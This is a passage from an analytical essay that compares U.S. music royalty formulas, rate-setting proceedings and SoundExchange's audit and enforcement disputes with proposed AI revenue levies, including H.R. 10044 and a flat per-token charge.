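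The label calculation is most useful for the bundle. With only the percentage, adding the fitness app would have cut the royalty from $930,000 to $165,000. The label calculation limits the fall to about a fifth, and the service would owe the same $747,500 whether music's share of the price was 50 percent, 85 percent or anywhere in between.

Spotify could therefore be right that a lower price for its audiobooks would not change what it owes. In 2025, when the audiobooks cost $9.99, the percentage came to 96 cents a month for an individual Premium subscriber. The label calculation exceeds that if the labels receive more than $3.91 per subscriber, about a third of the $11.99 price. The MLC argues that even a $1 cut would raise royalties, but on that plan it would do so only if the labels received less than about $4.10 per subscriber. The dispute over audiobook prices thus depends partly on Spotify's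 contracts with record labels.

Free services with advertisements have no floor. They owe a percentage of revenue or 26.2 percent of their label payments, whichever is greater, and the label-based amount has no cap. A free service that sold no advertisements would therefore still owe 26.2 percent of its label payments.

The total does not depend on how much subscribers listen. If the subscribers in the first column play 200 million songs of ordinary length in the month, each play earns just under half a cent, and if they play 400 million, each earns half as much. The unit that matters is the subscriber, and the regulation counts a family plan as 1.75 subscribers, a student plan as half of one, and artificial accounts as none.

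### Record labels and computing bills

The label calculation works as a check because record labels will resist being paid less. The service reports the figure itself. The regulation, as quoted in the Mechanical Licensing Collective's complaint, defines the figure as the expense that the service or its affiliates book for the recordings under standard accounting rules. But the service cannot lower that expense without paying the labels less, and a false figure would contradict the labels' own accounts.

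The check is not perfect. A label that owned a large stake in a streaming service would have less reason to hold out for a high price. If the label's contract gives it a percentage of the service's revenue, a cut in the service's price also reduces the label payment. The $1.10 cap further weakens the check for ordinary subscriptions.

An AI developer's largest comparable expense is computing. A developer that rents its computing from an unrelated cloud company receives a bill, and the cloud company wants that bill to be high. Suppose a levy took 3 percent of sales or 5 percent of computing costs, whichever was greater. The payment would depend on computing costs whenever they exceeded 60 percent of sales. A developer with $10 billion of sales and an $8 billion computing bill would owe $400 million. If it then gave away its chatbot and its sales fell to $4 billion, it would still owe $400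 million, whereas a levy on sales alone would collect $120 million. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar 2026) made a similar suggestion in May, that a tax should measure computing power as well as tokens so that companies could not game the token count. PRIA's summary of the bill that Casar introduced in August mentions no computing measure.

The method fails when the developer owns its data centres, as Google does. One part of the company supplies another, and neither has a reason to set a high price. The tax office could use the company's costs, but those depend on accounting choices. If the company buys $600 million of chips and assumes they will last three years, it records an annual cost of $200 million. If it assumes six years, the annual cost is $100 million, and the levy on it falls from $10 million to $5 million. An owner also doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin, so it would usually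 report a lower cost than a renter doing the same work. The levy would therefore give every developer a reason to build its own data centres, which only the richest can afford.

Renting computing does not always solve the problem either, because a cloud company that invests in the developer could charge it less and take more shares in return.

A streaming service pays labels for music that its customers hear, but a developer's computing bill includes the cost of training models that may never reach a customer. Under a levy tied to computing costs, a developer preparing its next model could owe the most in a year when it sold little. Lawmakers who want to slow the race to build larger models might like that result, but it has little to do with sharing revenue.

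Electricity is harder to disguise than computing costs. Leddy describes a bill by Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, that would charge data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity 1 cent for each kilowatt-hour they use. Salinas expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours. A utility meters a data centre in the same way whether the company using it owns or rents it, and the utility has no interest in understating the reading. But the reading does not separate the electricity used by a chatbot from that used by ordinary web hosting, so the charge would be a tax on data centres. To serve as a minimum for an AI levy, it would need another rule to divide the electricity between AI and other uses.

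### The two calculations in H.R. 10044

At the starting rates in Casar's bill, 2 percent of token value or 3 percent of AI receipts, the token calculation gives a larger amount only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the receipts. For a developer that sells $1 billion of tokens at market price and processes no others, the token calculation gives $20 million and the receipts calculation gives $30 million, so the token calculation doesn't change what the developer owes.

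Free tokens can increase what a developer owes. If the same developer also runs a free chatbot that processes $400 million worth of tokens, the token calculation gives $28 million and the developer still owes $30 million. The token calculation exceeds $30 million only if the developer gives away more than $500 million worth of tokens. If it gave away $1 billion worth, it would owe $40 million.

These figures follow PRIA in counting every token processed. If the tax covers only tokens sold, as the Office of Rep. Greg Casar describes it, the token calculation would rarely matter. The developer would have to sell its tokens for less than two-thirds of their market value, and the price customers pay is normally the best evidence of market value. Both rates also rise with unemployment, which could change the threshold. If each rose by one percentage point, to 3 percent of token value and 4 percent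 of receipts, the token calculation would apply once token value exceeded 1.33 times receipts.

Servers record how many tokens a developer processes, but somebody has to estimate what the tokens are worth, and for a chatbot subscription the estimates can vary widely. A customer might pay $20 a month and use 20 million tokens, which the developer sells to programmers at $10 per million. At the programmers' price, the tokens are worth $200 and the tax on them is $4. The developer could reply that the tokens' market value is the $20 that the subscriber pays for them. The token calculation would then give 40 cents, and the developer would instead owe 3 percent of the subscription, or 60 cents.

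The token calculation therefore depends on a price the developer sets, much as Spotify's royalty depends on the price of Audiobooks Access, so it is not an independent figure as label payments are. The Treasury could improve it by using the average price that unrelated customers paid for the same model during the year. A developer could reduce that average only by giving real discounts, which would cost far more than the 2 percent they saved. But a model the developer never sells separately, such as one built into a search engine, would have no such price.

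### Fifty cents per million tokens

A flat charge per token removes the need to estimate value. Digital Today reports that in May 2026 Mark Cuban proposed charging commercial AI providers less than 50 cents per million tokens, while exempting open-source models and any model people run on their own devices. Cuban expected this to raise about $10 billion a year at first. At the full 50 cents, that would require 20 quadrillion taxed tokens a year.

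The burden depends heavily on the model's price. The table compares a 50-cent charge with 3 percent of the price at four illustrative prices.

| Price per million tokens | 3 percent of the price | 50-cent charge as a share of the price |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 30 cents | 5 percent |
| $2 | 6 cents | 25 percent |
| 50 cents | 1.5 cents | 100 percent |
| 10 cents | 0.3 cents | 500 percent |

If the price of a given model's work fell tenfold a year, a fixed charge of 50 cents on work initially priced at $10 would rise from 5 percent of the price to 50 percent after one year and 500 percent after two. The AI Daily Brief estimates a far faster price decline.

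Songwriters already receive a flat charge for each download or physical copy of a song. The Copyright Royalty Judges' *Mechanical and Digital Phonorecord Delivery Rate Determination Proceeding* (2009) set it at 9.1 cents or 1.75 cents per minute of playing time, whichever was larger. Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026) gives the 2027 figures as 13.6 cents and 2.62 cents. Because the charge doesn't vary with price, at the 2027 rate it takes 10.5 percent of a $1.29 download and almost 20 percent of a 69-cent one. That is tolerable because downloads cost similar amounts and their prices change slowly. The judges adjust the charge for inflation each year. Doing the same with Cuban's charge would make the problem worse, because consumer prices usually rise while token prices fall. If Congress instead adjusted the charge to follow token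 prices, it would in effect be a percentage tax.

Cuban mainly argues that the charge would encourage companies to use fewer tokens and so less electricity. Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, answered that companies already have enough reason to be efficient, and that the tax would make foreign models more attractive. A flat charge could also lead companies to save tokens while using more electricity. Suppose a job takes 15 million tokens on a small model at 50 cents per million, or 1 million tokens on a large model at $10 per million. The small model is cheaper before the tax, at $7.50 against $10. With a tax of 50 cents per million tokens, the small model costs $15 and the large one $10.50. If prices roughly reflect the electricity each model uses, the tax would move the job to the model that uses more.

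A developer could reduce a flat charge per token by redefining the token, though this would achieve little under Casar's bill. If each token held twice as much text, the developer would owe half as much for the same text. To prevent this, Congress could define its own unit, such as a thousand characters. The download royalty addresses a similar problem with a charge per minute, which prevents a twenty-minute recording from costing the same as a three-minute song. Pictures, sound and a model's hidden reasoning would each need their own unit.

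A small charge per token could still be useful as a minimum. Suppose Congress charged developers 3 percent of sales or 1 cent per million tokens, whichever was greater. The minimum would not affect a model that sold for more than about 33 cents per million tokens. But a developer that gave away 100 trillion tokens in a month would owe $1 million on them, and nobody would have to estimate their value. The minimum would need regular cuts as prices fell, because at a price of 5 cents per million tokens it would amount to a 20 percent tax. The Copyright Royalty Board's usual five-year cycle would be too slow for that.

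A minimum per user, like the floor in the streaming formula, would last longer without adjustment, because a person still counts as one user however cheap tokens become. At 10 cents per user per month, a free chatbot with 100 million active users would owe at least $120 million a year. The developer would have to exclude automated accounts, as the streaming services do. A per-user minimum would not help with tokens that businesses buy to use in their own software, where there may be no user to count.

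## How the percentage is chosen

Satellite radio pays 15.5 percent of its revenue for the recordings it plays, and H.R. 10044 would take 3 percent of a developer's AI receipts. The royalty judges who set the 15.5 percent rate had to hear evidence, choose among the economists' methods and explain the result in writing, while Congress can set a 3 percent rate without giving a reason.

### Two legal standards

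The older standard, from the Copyright Act of 1976, requires a reasonable rate that serves four aims. The rate should make creative works as widely available as possible. It should give copyright owners a fair return and the companies that use their works a fair income. It should reflect what each side contributes in creativity, technology, investment and risk, and minimise disruption to the industries involved.

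The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Transmission of Sound Recordings* (2018) traces this test to Senate testimony in 1967. Record labels paid songwriters a royalty for each copy of a song. The labels' lawyer, Thurman Arnold, wanted a rate that left them a reasonable return on investment and divided the rewards equitably between the two sides. Robert Nathan, the music publishers' economist, replied that he had never encountered the idea of setting a rate by dividing creative rewards. He wanted Congress to abolish the statutory rate and let publishers bargain. Congress did not settle their argument, but it adopted the four factors after a law professor, Ernest Gellhorn, warned that "reasonableness" alone might leave the new royalty tribunal open to constitutional challenge.

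Judges applying the four factors usually start from market evidence and then adjust it, though the D.C. Circuit has confirmed that they may choose a rate unrelated to any market. They have read the disruption factor narrowly, to cover only rates that do substantial, immediate harm that threatens the service before the company has time to adapt.

For webcasters, the judges must instead estimate the rate a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed to in the marketplace. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 extended this standard to mechanical royalties and satellite radio, so judges setting those rates no longer weigh fairness and disruption as separate goals.

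No such marketplace exists for a licence that the seller has to grant, so the judges must imagine one. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit's *National Religious Broadcasters Noncommercial Music License Committee v. CRB* (2023) explains that the Board assumes an "effectively competitive" market. This assumption matters because each of the three major record labels, Universal, Sony and Warner, controls so many popular recordings that a general music service cannot do without it. If one label raises its price, the service has to charge its subscribers more, and some of them leave. The label keeps the whole increase but shares the loss of subscribers with the other two. Each label therefore has a reason to ask for too much, and the judges have found that on-demand services pay more than even a single monopolist would charge.

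### Comparable deals

Judges have most often relied on benchmarks. They check whether a benchmark deal involves the same kinds of buyers and sellers bargaining over the same rights, then adjust its price for any differences.

In the satellite radio case for 2018, SoundExchange's economist Jonathan Orszag started from the share of revenue that on-demand services such as Spotify and Apple Music paid the labels. He halved it because about half the value of a satellite subscription comes from talk, sport and other non-music programmes, which gave 28 percent of revenue. If the judges wanted to allow for the labels' market power, he suggested they cut the rate by 12 percent, as they had in an earlier webcasting case, to 24.6 percent. The judges rejected the comparison. The comparison works only if customers see the two services as close substitutes, and even SoundExchange's surveys found that most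 satellite subscribers would not replace satellite radio with an on-demand service.

Sirius XM's economist, Carl Shapiro, offered a benchmark that seemed much closer. The company had signed direct licences with almost 500 independent labels, so the buyer and the rights were the same as in the case. But those licences covered only 6.4 percent of the tracks on its playlists, and they included benefits that nobody had put a value on, such as freedom from SoundExchange's administrative fee.

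A deeper weakness of direct licences is circularity. Suppose both sides expect the Board to set a rate of 11 percent. A label has no reason to accept 8 percent, because it can collect 11 under the statutory licence, and Sirius XM has no reason to pay 14. They will agree on something near 11, and the deal will then look like market evidence for 11. Shapiro conceded that the statutory rate acts as a "magnet", although he thought it was pulling prices up. Deals with on-demand services avoid this problem because no tribunal sets their price, but they reflect the labels' market power, which the judges are trying to exclude.

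Settlements are imperfect benchmarks too. Religious broadcasters asked the Board for a lower rate based on SoundExchange's settlement with National Public Radio. The Board refused because the settlement price also reflected the avoided lawsuit, NPR's payment in advance, and its work collecting reports from hundreds of stations. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld that decision in 2023, agreeing that whoever proposes a benchmark has to adjust it for such differences.

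In the same proceeding, benchmarks worked better for free webcasters. SoundExchange, Pandora and Google each based a benchmark on voluntary licences. After the Board's adjustments, SoundExchange's and Pandora's benchmarks gave $0.0023 per performance and Google's gave $0.0021. Agreement this close requires a good supply of real deals. The Board chose Google's figure, mainly because it rested on a more detailed analysis of each label.

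When judges find no usable benchmark, they can start from the existing rate. Music Choice paid 7.5 percent of revenue until 2012. The judges then raised its rate to 8.5 percent, phased in over two years, because the company planned to expand from 46 channels to as many as 300. The expansion did not happen, and the judges returned the rate to 7.5 percent for 2018, though they had no convincing evidence that 7.5 percent had been right.

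### Dividing the gains from a deal

Economists can also model the bargain itself. The Shapley value divides a group's joint earnings among its members. Each member's share is the amount it would add if the members joined one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

Suppose a streaming service would earn $90 after its other costs if it had the catalogues of both Label A and Label B, but nothing if either were missing. Whoever joins last then adds the whole $90.

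| Order of joining | Service adds | Label A adds | Label B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, A, B | $0 | $0 | $90 |
| Service, B, A | $0 | $90 | $0 |
| A, service, B | $0 | $0 | $90 |
| B, service, A | $0 | $90 | $0 |
| A, B, service | $90 | $0 | $0 |
| B, A, service | $90 | $0 | $0 |
| **Average** | **$30** | **$30** | **$30** |

If a streaming service needs both of two labels, the three parties each get a third of the $90 in earnings, so the labels together take $60. If the labels merged, there would be only two parties and the merged label would get $45, although the music would be the same. If customers were happy with either catalogue, the service would get $60 and each label $15. The royalty therefore ranges from a third of the earnings to two-thirds, depending on whether the service can do without a label.

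The judges faced this problem in the webcasting case for 2021 to 2025. SoundExchange's economist Robert Willig used a Shapley model that assumed a few powerful labels. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, the Board treated the model only as a "limited guidepost" because it concluded that the labels' market power had made Willig's rates too high by an unknown amount. The Board also rejected the model Shapiro built for the webcasters because some of the evidence he needed was missing.

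A related method, the Nash bargaining solution, gives each side what it would earn without a deal, plus a share of the extra profit from making one. Music Choice's economist, Gregory Crawford, used it to propose a royalty of 1.4 to 5.6 percent of revenue. The top of his range is four times the bottom because he assumed that the labels would win anywhere from 20 to 80 percent of the extra profit. SoundExchange's expert changed several of Crawford's other inputs and got 9 to 36 percent. The Copyright Royalty Board found that Crawford had no way to measure bargaining power and rejected the model, as it had five years earlier.

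### Satellite radio and opportunity cost

SDARS I, the first satellite radio proceeding, raised the royalty from 6 to 8 percent of revenue. SDARS II set it at 9 percent for 2013, rising to 11 percent for 2017, and SDARS III raised it to 15.5 percent from 2018. XM and Sirius were both close to bankruptcy before they merged. In SDARS II, the judges still allowed for the cost of launching and replacing satellites. By SDARS III, that cost was no longer a persuasive reason for a lower rate, because the merged company had generated $1.32 billion in 2015 that it could distribute to investors.

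In SDARS III, SoundExchange asked for the greater of 23 percent of revenue or a monthly charge per subscriber, starting at $2.48. Sirius XM proposed 8.1 percent and argued that any rate up to the existing 11 percent would fit the evidence. The judges refused the greater-of formula because no economist had explained its advantages. They also thought it would shift too much risk to Sirius XM, and that the parties would still have to argue about revenue to determine which amount was greater.

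To set the percentage for satellite radio, the Copyright Royalty Judges relied on the labels' opportunity cost, the income a label gives up by licensing the service. Supplying another copy of a recording costs a label almost nothing, but the label loses income from listeners who would pay for music in some other way if they did not have satellite radio.

Willig estimated this cost by working out where departing Sirius XM subscribers would go and multiplying each group's share by what labels earn per person in it. In a survey by Ravi Dhar, among those who would cancel and knew what they would do, 31 percent said they would take out a new on-demand subscription. The Board kept the exact payments confidential, but its published percentages imply that labels earned about $5.75 a month from each on-demand subscriber. New on-demand subscriptions contributed 31 percent of that, or about $1.78 per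 departing subscriber. Internet radio, CDs, downloads and smaller sources brought the total to $2.55 a month, roughly 24 percent of Sirius XM's revenue per subscriber.

But Dhar had offered ordinary radio as an answer only to people who had first rejected any paid service and then said they would listen to free music. He had also told respondents not to count services they already subscribed to. Sirius XM's expert, John Hauser, ran a new version that offered both choices openly. About 78 percent said they would listen to ordinary radio, and only 15 percent would buy a new on-demand subscription. Joseph Farrell, an economist for Sirius XM, used these answers to cut the cost to $1.44.

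Dhar then noticed that 24 of Hauser's respondents had said they did not have an on-demand subscription, then said they would use one. Counting them as new subscribers raised the figure from 15 percent to 19 percent. The judges accepted that correction, which brought the cost to about $1.66 a month, or 15.5 percent of revenue. For a company with 31 million subscribers, the gap between $2.55 and $1.66 a month came to more than $300 million a year, and it resulted mainly from how the two questionnaires presented free radio.

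Sirius XM objected that Willig had calculated what the whole industry would lose if every label withdrew at once. It argued that a single label's withdrawal would drive away only some subscribers, so that label would give up much less by licensing. The judges answered that the evidence showed Sirius XM needed all three major labels, so any one of them could shut down the service by withdrawing.

Sirius XM also pointed out that the labels' market power inflated the payments from on-demand services. The judges did not correct for this, because the calculation also counted the many people who would switch to ordinary radio, which pays labels nothing. They reasoned that the high and low prices offset each other, and that Sirius XM had market power of its own as the only satellite company. This is the weakest part of the decision, because nobody showed that counting ordinary radio lowered the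 rate by as much as the labels' market power raised it. Radio pays nothing because Congress exempted it, and paid internet radio services generally pay rates that the Board sets. If Congress made radio stations pay for recordings, this method would raise Sirius XM's rate too, even if nothing about satellite radio changed.

The judges decided that Sirius XM's profits were not a separate reason to raise the rate, but did show that the company could afford to pay 15.5 percent. Sirius XM passes part of the cost on to subscribers. By April 2016 its most popular plan included a $2.22 "U.S. Music Royalty Fee", and the total price had risen 41 percent in ten years with almost no effect on cancellations.

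Fox Business' *Sirius XM Satellite Radio to Pay Higher Royalty Rate Starting in 2018* (2017) put the increase at almost 41 percent and reported that the head of the labels' trade association still thought the rate was too low. Sirius XM asked for a rehearing, and the judges were considering a cut to no less than 14.7 percent when Congress passed the Music Modernization Act, which fixed the rate at 15.5 percent until the end of 2027.

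The next proceeding, which will set rates for 2028 to 2032, has begun, and PolicyRisk's *Royalty Remix* (2025) gives 30 January 2026 as the deadline for joining. This proceeding will be the first for satellite radio under the willing-buyer standard, so Sirius XM will not be able to use the old disruption factor to argue against another large increase.

### Streaming from 11.4 to 15.1 percent

Phonorecords III used the four-factor test because it began before the law changed. The streaming services wanted to keep the terms of an earlier settlement, with a main rate of 10.5 percent of revenue. The publishers and songwriters wanted to replace the percentage with the greater of $0.0015 per play and $1.06 per user per month.

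Two of the three judges adopted neither proposal, and the third dissented. The majority kept a royalty based on revenue, raised the rate in steps to 15.1 percent, and combined it with an uncapped share of what services paid the labels. They drew on the economists' Shapley models to judge how to divide the total between songs and recordings.

In 2020 the D.C. Circuit set aside the new rates and structure, along with the change to the bundle formula. According to the Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Making and Distributing Phonorecords* (2023), the court objected to the rates because the Board's judges had not warned the parties that they might combine a new structure with much higher, uncapped rates. The judges had also not explained why they rejected the earlier settlement as a benchmark.

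On the second attempt, which ended after the rates had expired, the judges adopted the services' structure and kept the percentages from their own first decision. They found the earlier settlement a better benchmark than anything the other side had offered, and restored the cap on the label calculation. But they replaced the settlement's 10.5 percent with 11.4 percent for 2018, 12.3 for 2019, 13.3 for 2020, 14.2 for 2021 and 15.1 for 2022, to comply with the four factors and the court's ruling.

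Both kinds of evidence behind the compromise had limits. The old settlement was an actual agreement, but the parties had made it to end an earlier rate case, so 10.5 percent partly reflected how they expected the judges to rule. The Shapley models avoided this problem, but they depended on assumptions about who could do without whom.

### A levy has no market price

None of these methods can set the rate of an AI levy, because each needs something that somebody buys or gives up. A developer buys nothing when it pays a levy, so a willing buyer would pay nothing. A developer might promise money to win goodwill or avoid a harsher law, but a benchmark based on such promises would be circular, much like the satellite licences, because it would measure what developers expected Congress to do. Amodei's 3 percent is evidence of what one chief executive considers bearable.

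Opportunity cost fails for a similar reason. A label that refuses one streaming service can earn money from another, but a government that lets a developer operate has not turned down another customer for the same right.

A Shapley calculation would at least produce a number. If the developer and the public were both indispensable, the public would get half the profit. If the chip maker and the cloud company were also indispensable, the public's share would fall to a quarter. Somebody would have to decide which parties to count as indispensable, and that decision would determine the rate.

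Lawmakers can also justify a percentage by starting with the money they need. In SDARS III, Willig tried this on the labels' behalf with Ramsey pricing, an economic method for raising a fixed sum from several groups of customers with the least harm by charging more to those who will keep buying when the price rises. His target was $800 million a year, his estimate of what streaming had cost the labels in lost downloads. The Copyright Royalty Board found this unhelpful because he had not shown how much the labels needed or what the other services would contribute.

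Congress would have an easier task because it can decide how much to spend. If a jobs programme costs $10 billion a year and taxable AI sales are $200 billion, the rate is 5 percent. If sales double, the rate falls to 2.5 percent and the public still receives $10 billion, with no share of the industry's growth. This method is also risky when taxable sales shrink, because the rate has to rise to raise the same amount. The Federal Communications Commission calculates a similar charge on telephone companies every quarter to subsidise rural, school and low-income service. The rate rose from about 6 percent of interstate and international revenue in 2000 to more than 36 percent in 2025, largely because customers moved to services that the charge did not cover.

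Estimating harm comes closest to opportunity-cost reasoning. Suppose a fifth of AI spending replaces workers, and each of those dollars replaces $2 of wages. Every $100 of AI sales would then eliminate $40 of wages. If the government loses 25 cents in tax on each dollar of lost wages, it loses $10, so a 10 percent levy would cover the loss. If half the workers quickly find jobs at the same pay, the levy falls to 5 percent, and if four-fifths do, it falls to 2 percent.

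How much displaced workers lose depends on what they do next, just as Sirius XM's royalty depended on where its subscribers would go. But economists can measure workers' losses better, by following their actual earnings over time instead of asking people to imagine cancelling a subscription. This method could justify the rate of a levy meant to compensate for lost work, but not one meant to share gains, because a developer might earn enormous profits without displacing anyone.

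Payment for training data is the one case with a real market price, because a developer that needs a publisher's archive can negotiate a licence for it. Settlements are less useful evidence of that price because they also reflect the risk of a trial. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, but the claims concerned pirated copies, and the judge had already ruled that training on books Anthropic had bought was fair use. Even a perfect price for training data would not help Congress decide what developers owe people other than authors and publishers, such as call-centre workers.

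Some governments already charge technology companies a percentage of revenue through digital services taxes. France has charged 3 percent of certain online revenue since 2019, and Britain has charged 2 percent since 2020. These taxes show that large technology companies can pay such a charge and stay in the market. That doesn't make 3 percent the right share, because governments adopted the taxes as temporary measures while they negotiated over how to tax multinational profits.

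Comparing such a rate with the corporate tax gives a sense of its size. At the American rate of 21 percent, a company with a profit margin of about 14 percent pays 3 percent of its revenue in tax, so a 3 percent levy would equal the tax on a fairly ordinary margin. Britain's digital services tax lets companies with low margins use a different calculation, under which a loss-making business owes nothing. An AI levy with that rule would be easier on struggling developers, but it would bring back the arguments about costs that a levy on revenue avoids.

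### A tribunal or a statute

One argument for letting a tribunal set the rate is that fixed rates become badly outdated. Congress left songwriters' two-cent royalty unchanged for 67 years. Judges raised satellite radio's royalty as the companies recovered from near-bankruptcy, and explained each change in public. AI companies' finances could change faster than radio's, and a tribunal could hear evidence about profits, prices and jobs every few years.

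That evidence would be expensive. SDARS III set rates for one satellite company and a handful of cable music services, and the parties called 35 witnesses, 15 of them experts. This effort helps music judges estimate a market price, but a levy has no market price for a tribunal to estimate under a willing-buyer standard. Under something like the four factors, the tribunal could consider a fair return and disruption, but then three appointed judges would be deciding how much of an industry's income belongs to the public. They might well start from the old rate because they had nothing better, as the Board did with Music Choice.

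Delegating a tax also raises a constitutional question much like the one that worried Gellhorn. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the telephone charge, partly because Congress had limited it to an amount sufficient to pay for the service. It would therefore probably be constitutional for an agency to calculate an AI levy from the cost of a defined programme, but a levy meant to collect the public's fair share would be easier to challenge.

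If a levy is meant to share gains, Congress should choose the percentage itself and take responsibility for it. It could phase the rate in, as the judges did with streaming, and have it expire after five years so that it could not go unchanged as the two-cent royalty did. An agency could still update figures that can be determined from evidence, such as the market value of a million tokens. A levy tied to lost work would suit a tribunal better, because the judges could measure wages and tax receipts.

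## Audits and the power to sue for underpayment

The company that owes royalties calculates the amount, no matter who sets the percentage. Spotify calculates how much of a Premium subscription counts as music revenue, and Sirius XM calculates how much of its revenue comes from satellite radio. The collectives can check these figures, but in August 2025 a federal judge ruled that SoundExchange cannot sue a service that underpays.

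### From monthly statement to audit

The Code of Federal Regulations sets out much the same routine for webcasters and satellite radio:

1. Within 45 days of the end of each month, the company sends SoundExchange a payment and a statement showing how it calculated the sum.
2. An officer or other authorised person signs the statement to certify that it is accurate.
3. If the money is late, the company owes a further 1.5 percent of it for each month of delay.
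4. SoundExchange may audit the company once a year. The audit can cover any of the previous three calendar years, but SoundExchange can examine each year only once. It must send a notice to the company and to the Copyright Royalty Board.
5. An independent accountant, whom the notice names, examines the books. SoundExchange cannot pay this auditor a share of whatever the audit recovers.
6. The auditor normally discusses draft findings with the company, so that it can correct factual errors, and then reports to SoundExchange.
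7. The company pays any shortfall. SoundExchange pays for the audit, unless the shortfall is 10 percent or more, in which case the company does.

The three-year limit puts pressure on the collective to act before its audit rights expire. SoundExchange's *Notice of Intent to Audit SiriusXM for CY 2022, 2023 and 2024* (Beiter, 2025) named Cable Audit Associates as the auditor on 12 December 2025. If SoundExchange had waited three more weeks, it would have lost the right to audit 2022.

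The 10 percent threshold favours large companies. When the Board set the satellite rate for 2018, its figures implied royalties of about $600 million a year. Sirius XM could therefore have underpaid by $50 million, and SoundExchange would still have had to pay for the audit that found it.

Congress wrote similar audit terms for streaming services into section 115. But a good monthly report can reveal a problem long before an audit does. The MLC did not need an audit to learn that Spotify had started treating Premium as a bundle, and it sued the day after the first report reflecting the change was due. The monthly return for an AI levy could also reveal such changes early if it listed every bundle and the price the company had assigned to each part.

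Audit terms can be challenged in court. The Board's satellite decision also imposed stricter audit requirements on Music Choice. In August 2020 the D.C. Circuit held, in an opinion by Judge Rao, that the Board had acted arbitrarily in changing the requirements, and sent them back for reconsideration. An agency that tightens the audit rules for an AI levy could expect a similar challenge. Congress could avoid much of this risk by putting the main audit terms in the statute, as it did for the MLC.

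### Satellite and streaming in one package

Sirius XM sells packages that combine satellite radio with internet streaming. It owes royalties of 15.5 percent on its satellite revenue, but a fixed sum for each recording it streams to a listener. Suppose a package costs $20 a month and the subscriber streams 100 recordings. If the company attributes $4 of the price to streaming, it owes $2.48 for satellite radio. If it attributes $10 to streaming, it owes $1.55. The streaming royalty is 32 cents in both cases at the 2025 rate. Each dollar the company attributes to streaming instead of satellite radio therefore saves it 15.5 cents.

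SoundExchange alleges that Sirius XM did this by inflating the value of the streaming part, according to Radio Ink's *SoundExchange Lawsuit Against SiriusXM Put on Hold* (2025). SoundExchange hired the accountants Adeptus Partners to audit the 2018 payments, and says they found an underpayment that Sirius XM did not pay. It sued in Virginia in August 2023, claiming about $10 million for 2018 and roughly $150 million in all. At a rate of 15.5 percent, a $10 million shortfall would mean that about $65 million of revenue was wrongly attributed to streaming. By September 2025 SoundExchange put the total at $400 million, Complete Music Update (2025) reported.

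Sirius XM denies wrongdoing. It has pointed out that it paid artists and rights holders more than $5 billion over a decade, according to Radio & Television Business Report's *SiriusXM, SoundExchange Royalty Case Paused for Settlement Talks*. That total doesn't show that it divided the revenue from its packages correctly.

The Virginia court moved the case to New York at Sirius XM's request. Sirius XM filed counterclaims there, then argued that section 114 gives SoundExchange no right to sue. SoundExchange asked permission to seek dismissal of the counterclaims, arguing that section 114 likewise gave Sirius XM no right to bring them. Sirius XM withdrew the counterclaims.

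In May 2025, just before the judge planned to rule, both sides asked for a pause to negotiate, but the talks failed. On 7 August, Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald's *Memorandum and Order* (2025) dismissed the case without deciding whether Sirius XM had underpaid.

### Two readings of section 114

Section 114 does not expressly give SoundExchange a right to sue, but it does let SoundExchange deduct certain costs from royalties before distributing them, including the costs of "licensing and enforcement of rights". SoundExchange reads this as proof that Congress expected it to go to court when necessary. In a statement quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *SoundExchange slams judge’s ruling in SiriusXM case*, it argued that Congress could not have told it to collect royalties without giving it a way to hold services to account.

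Buchwald replied that enforcement can mean audits, negotiation or arbitration. The clause mentions the costs of negotiations and arbitration, but not of lawsuits. She also thought Congress was unlikely to put a power to sue in a provision about accounting. She relied most on the contrast with section 115, which expressly lets the MLC sue in federal court for damages and an injunction. Congress amended both sections in October 2018 and gave that power only to the MLC.

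Her point about arbitration is the weakest of these. The clause covers enforcement costs "including" those of negotiation and arbitration, and lawyers ordinarily read "including" as introducing examples, not a complete list. She also cited the Copyright Office's 2015 report, which warned Congress that SoundExchange could not properly police services that did not pay. But the Office proposed a power to terminate the service's licence, so Congress's failure to adopt it is little evidence of whether SoundExchange could already sue.

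The comparison with the MLC is much harder for SoundExchange to answer. SoundExchange argued that a 2018 law cannot show what Congress meant by "enforcement" in 2002. That is fair, but SoundExchange still needs evidence that Congress meant to let it sue, and the Supreme Court has told judges not to create a right to sue that Congress left out. SoundExchange's earlier lawsuits did not help either, because they had been settled or withdrawn, gone to the Board, or depended on other parts of the Copyright Act. In a 2017 case against the background-music company Muzak, the D.C. Circuit asked both sides to explain the source of SoundExchange's right to sue, then decided the case without answering that question.

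In *Chopped and Screwed*, a student law journal article, Wood (2026) argues that Buchwald misread the structure of the law. Wood argues that Congress designed SoundExchange as the enforcer that would make the licence workable, and compares it with ASCAP and BMI, which do sue. Buchwald had already distinguished those two because they are private organisations that enforce their members' rights. SoundExchange collects for copyright owners whether or not they join, and funds its work with a fee of 4 to 6 percent of the royalties. Under current law, Buchwald's reading seems more likely to survive an appeal, although Wood is right about the practical problem it creates.

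Buchwald thought SoundExchange could still encourage payment by threatening "potentially costly and invasive audits". An audit costs a large company little if SoundExchange has to pay for it, and in 2018 the alleged shortfall was less than 2 percent of the annual royalties implied by the Board's figures. She also noted that copyright owners can sue for themselves. The major labels could afford to sue, but performers, who receive half of these royalties by statute, have no copyright claim unless they own the recording.

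SoundExchange filed its notice of appeal to the Second Circuit in September (SoundExchange, 2025). The appeal was still pending in December, when a California judge paused SoundExchange's suit against the speaker maker Sonos to await the result. SoundExchange was seeking more than $3 million in that case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sonos Gets SoundExchange Royalty Suit Pause for Sirius XM Appeal* (2025). The judge reasoned that if the Second Circuit upheld Buchwald's ruling, SoundExchange could not pursue Sonos either, but paused the suit instead of dismissing it at once, as Sonos had asked.

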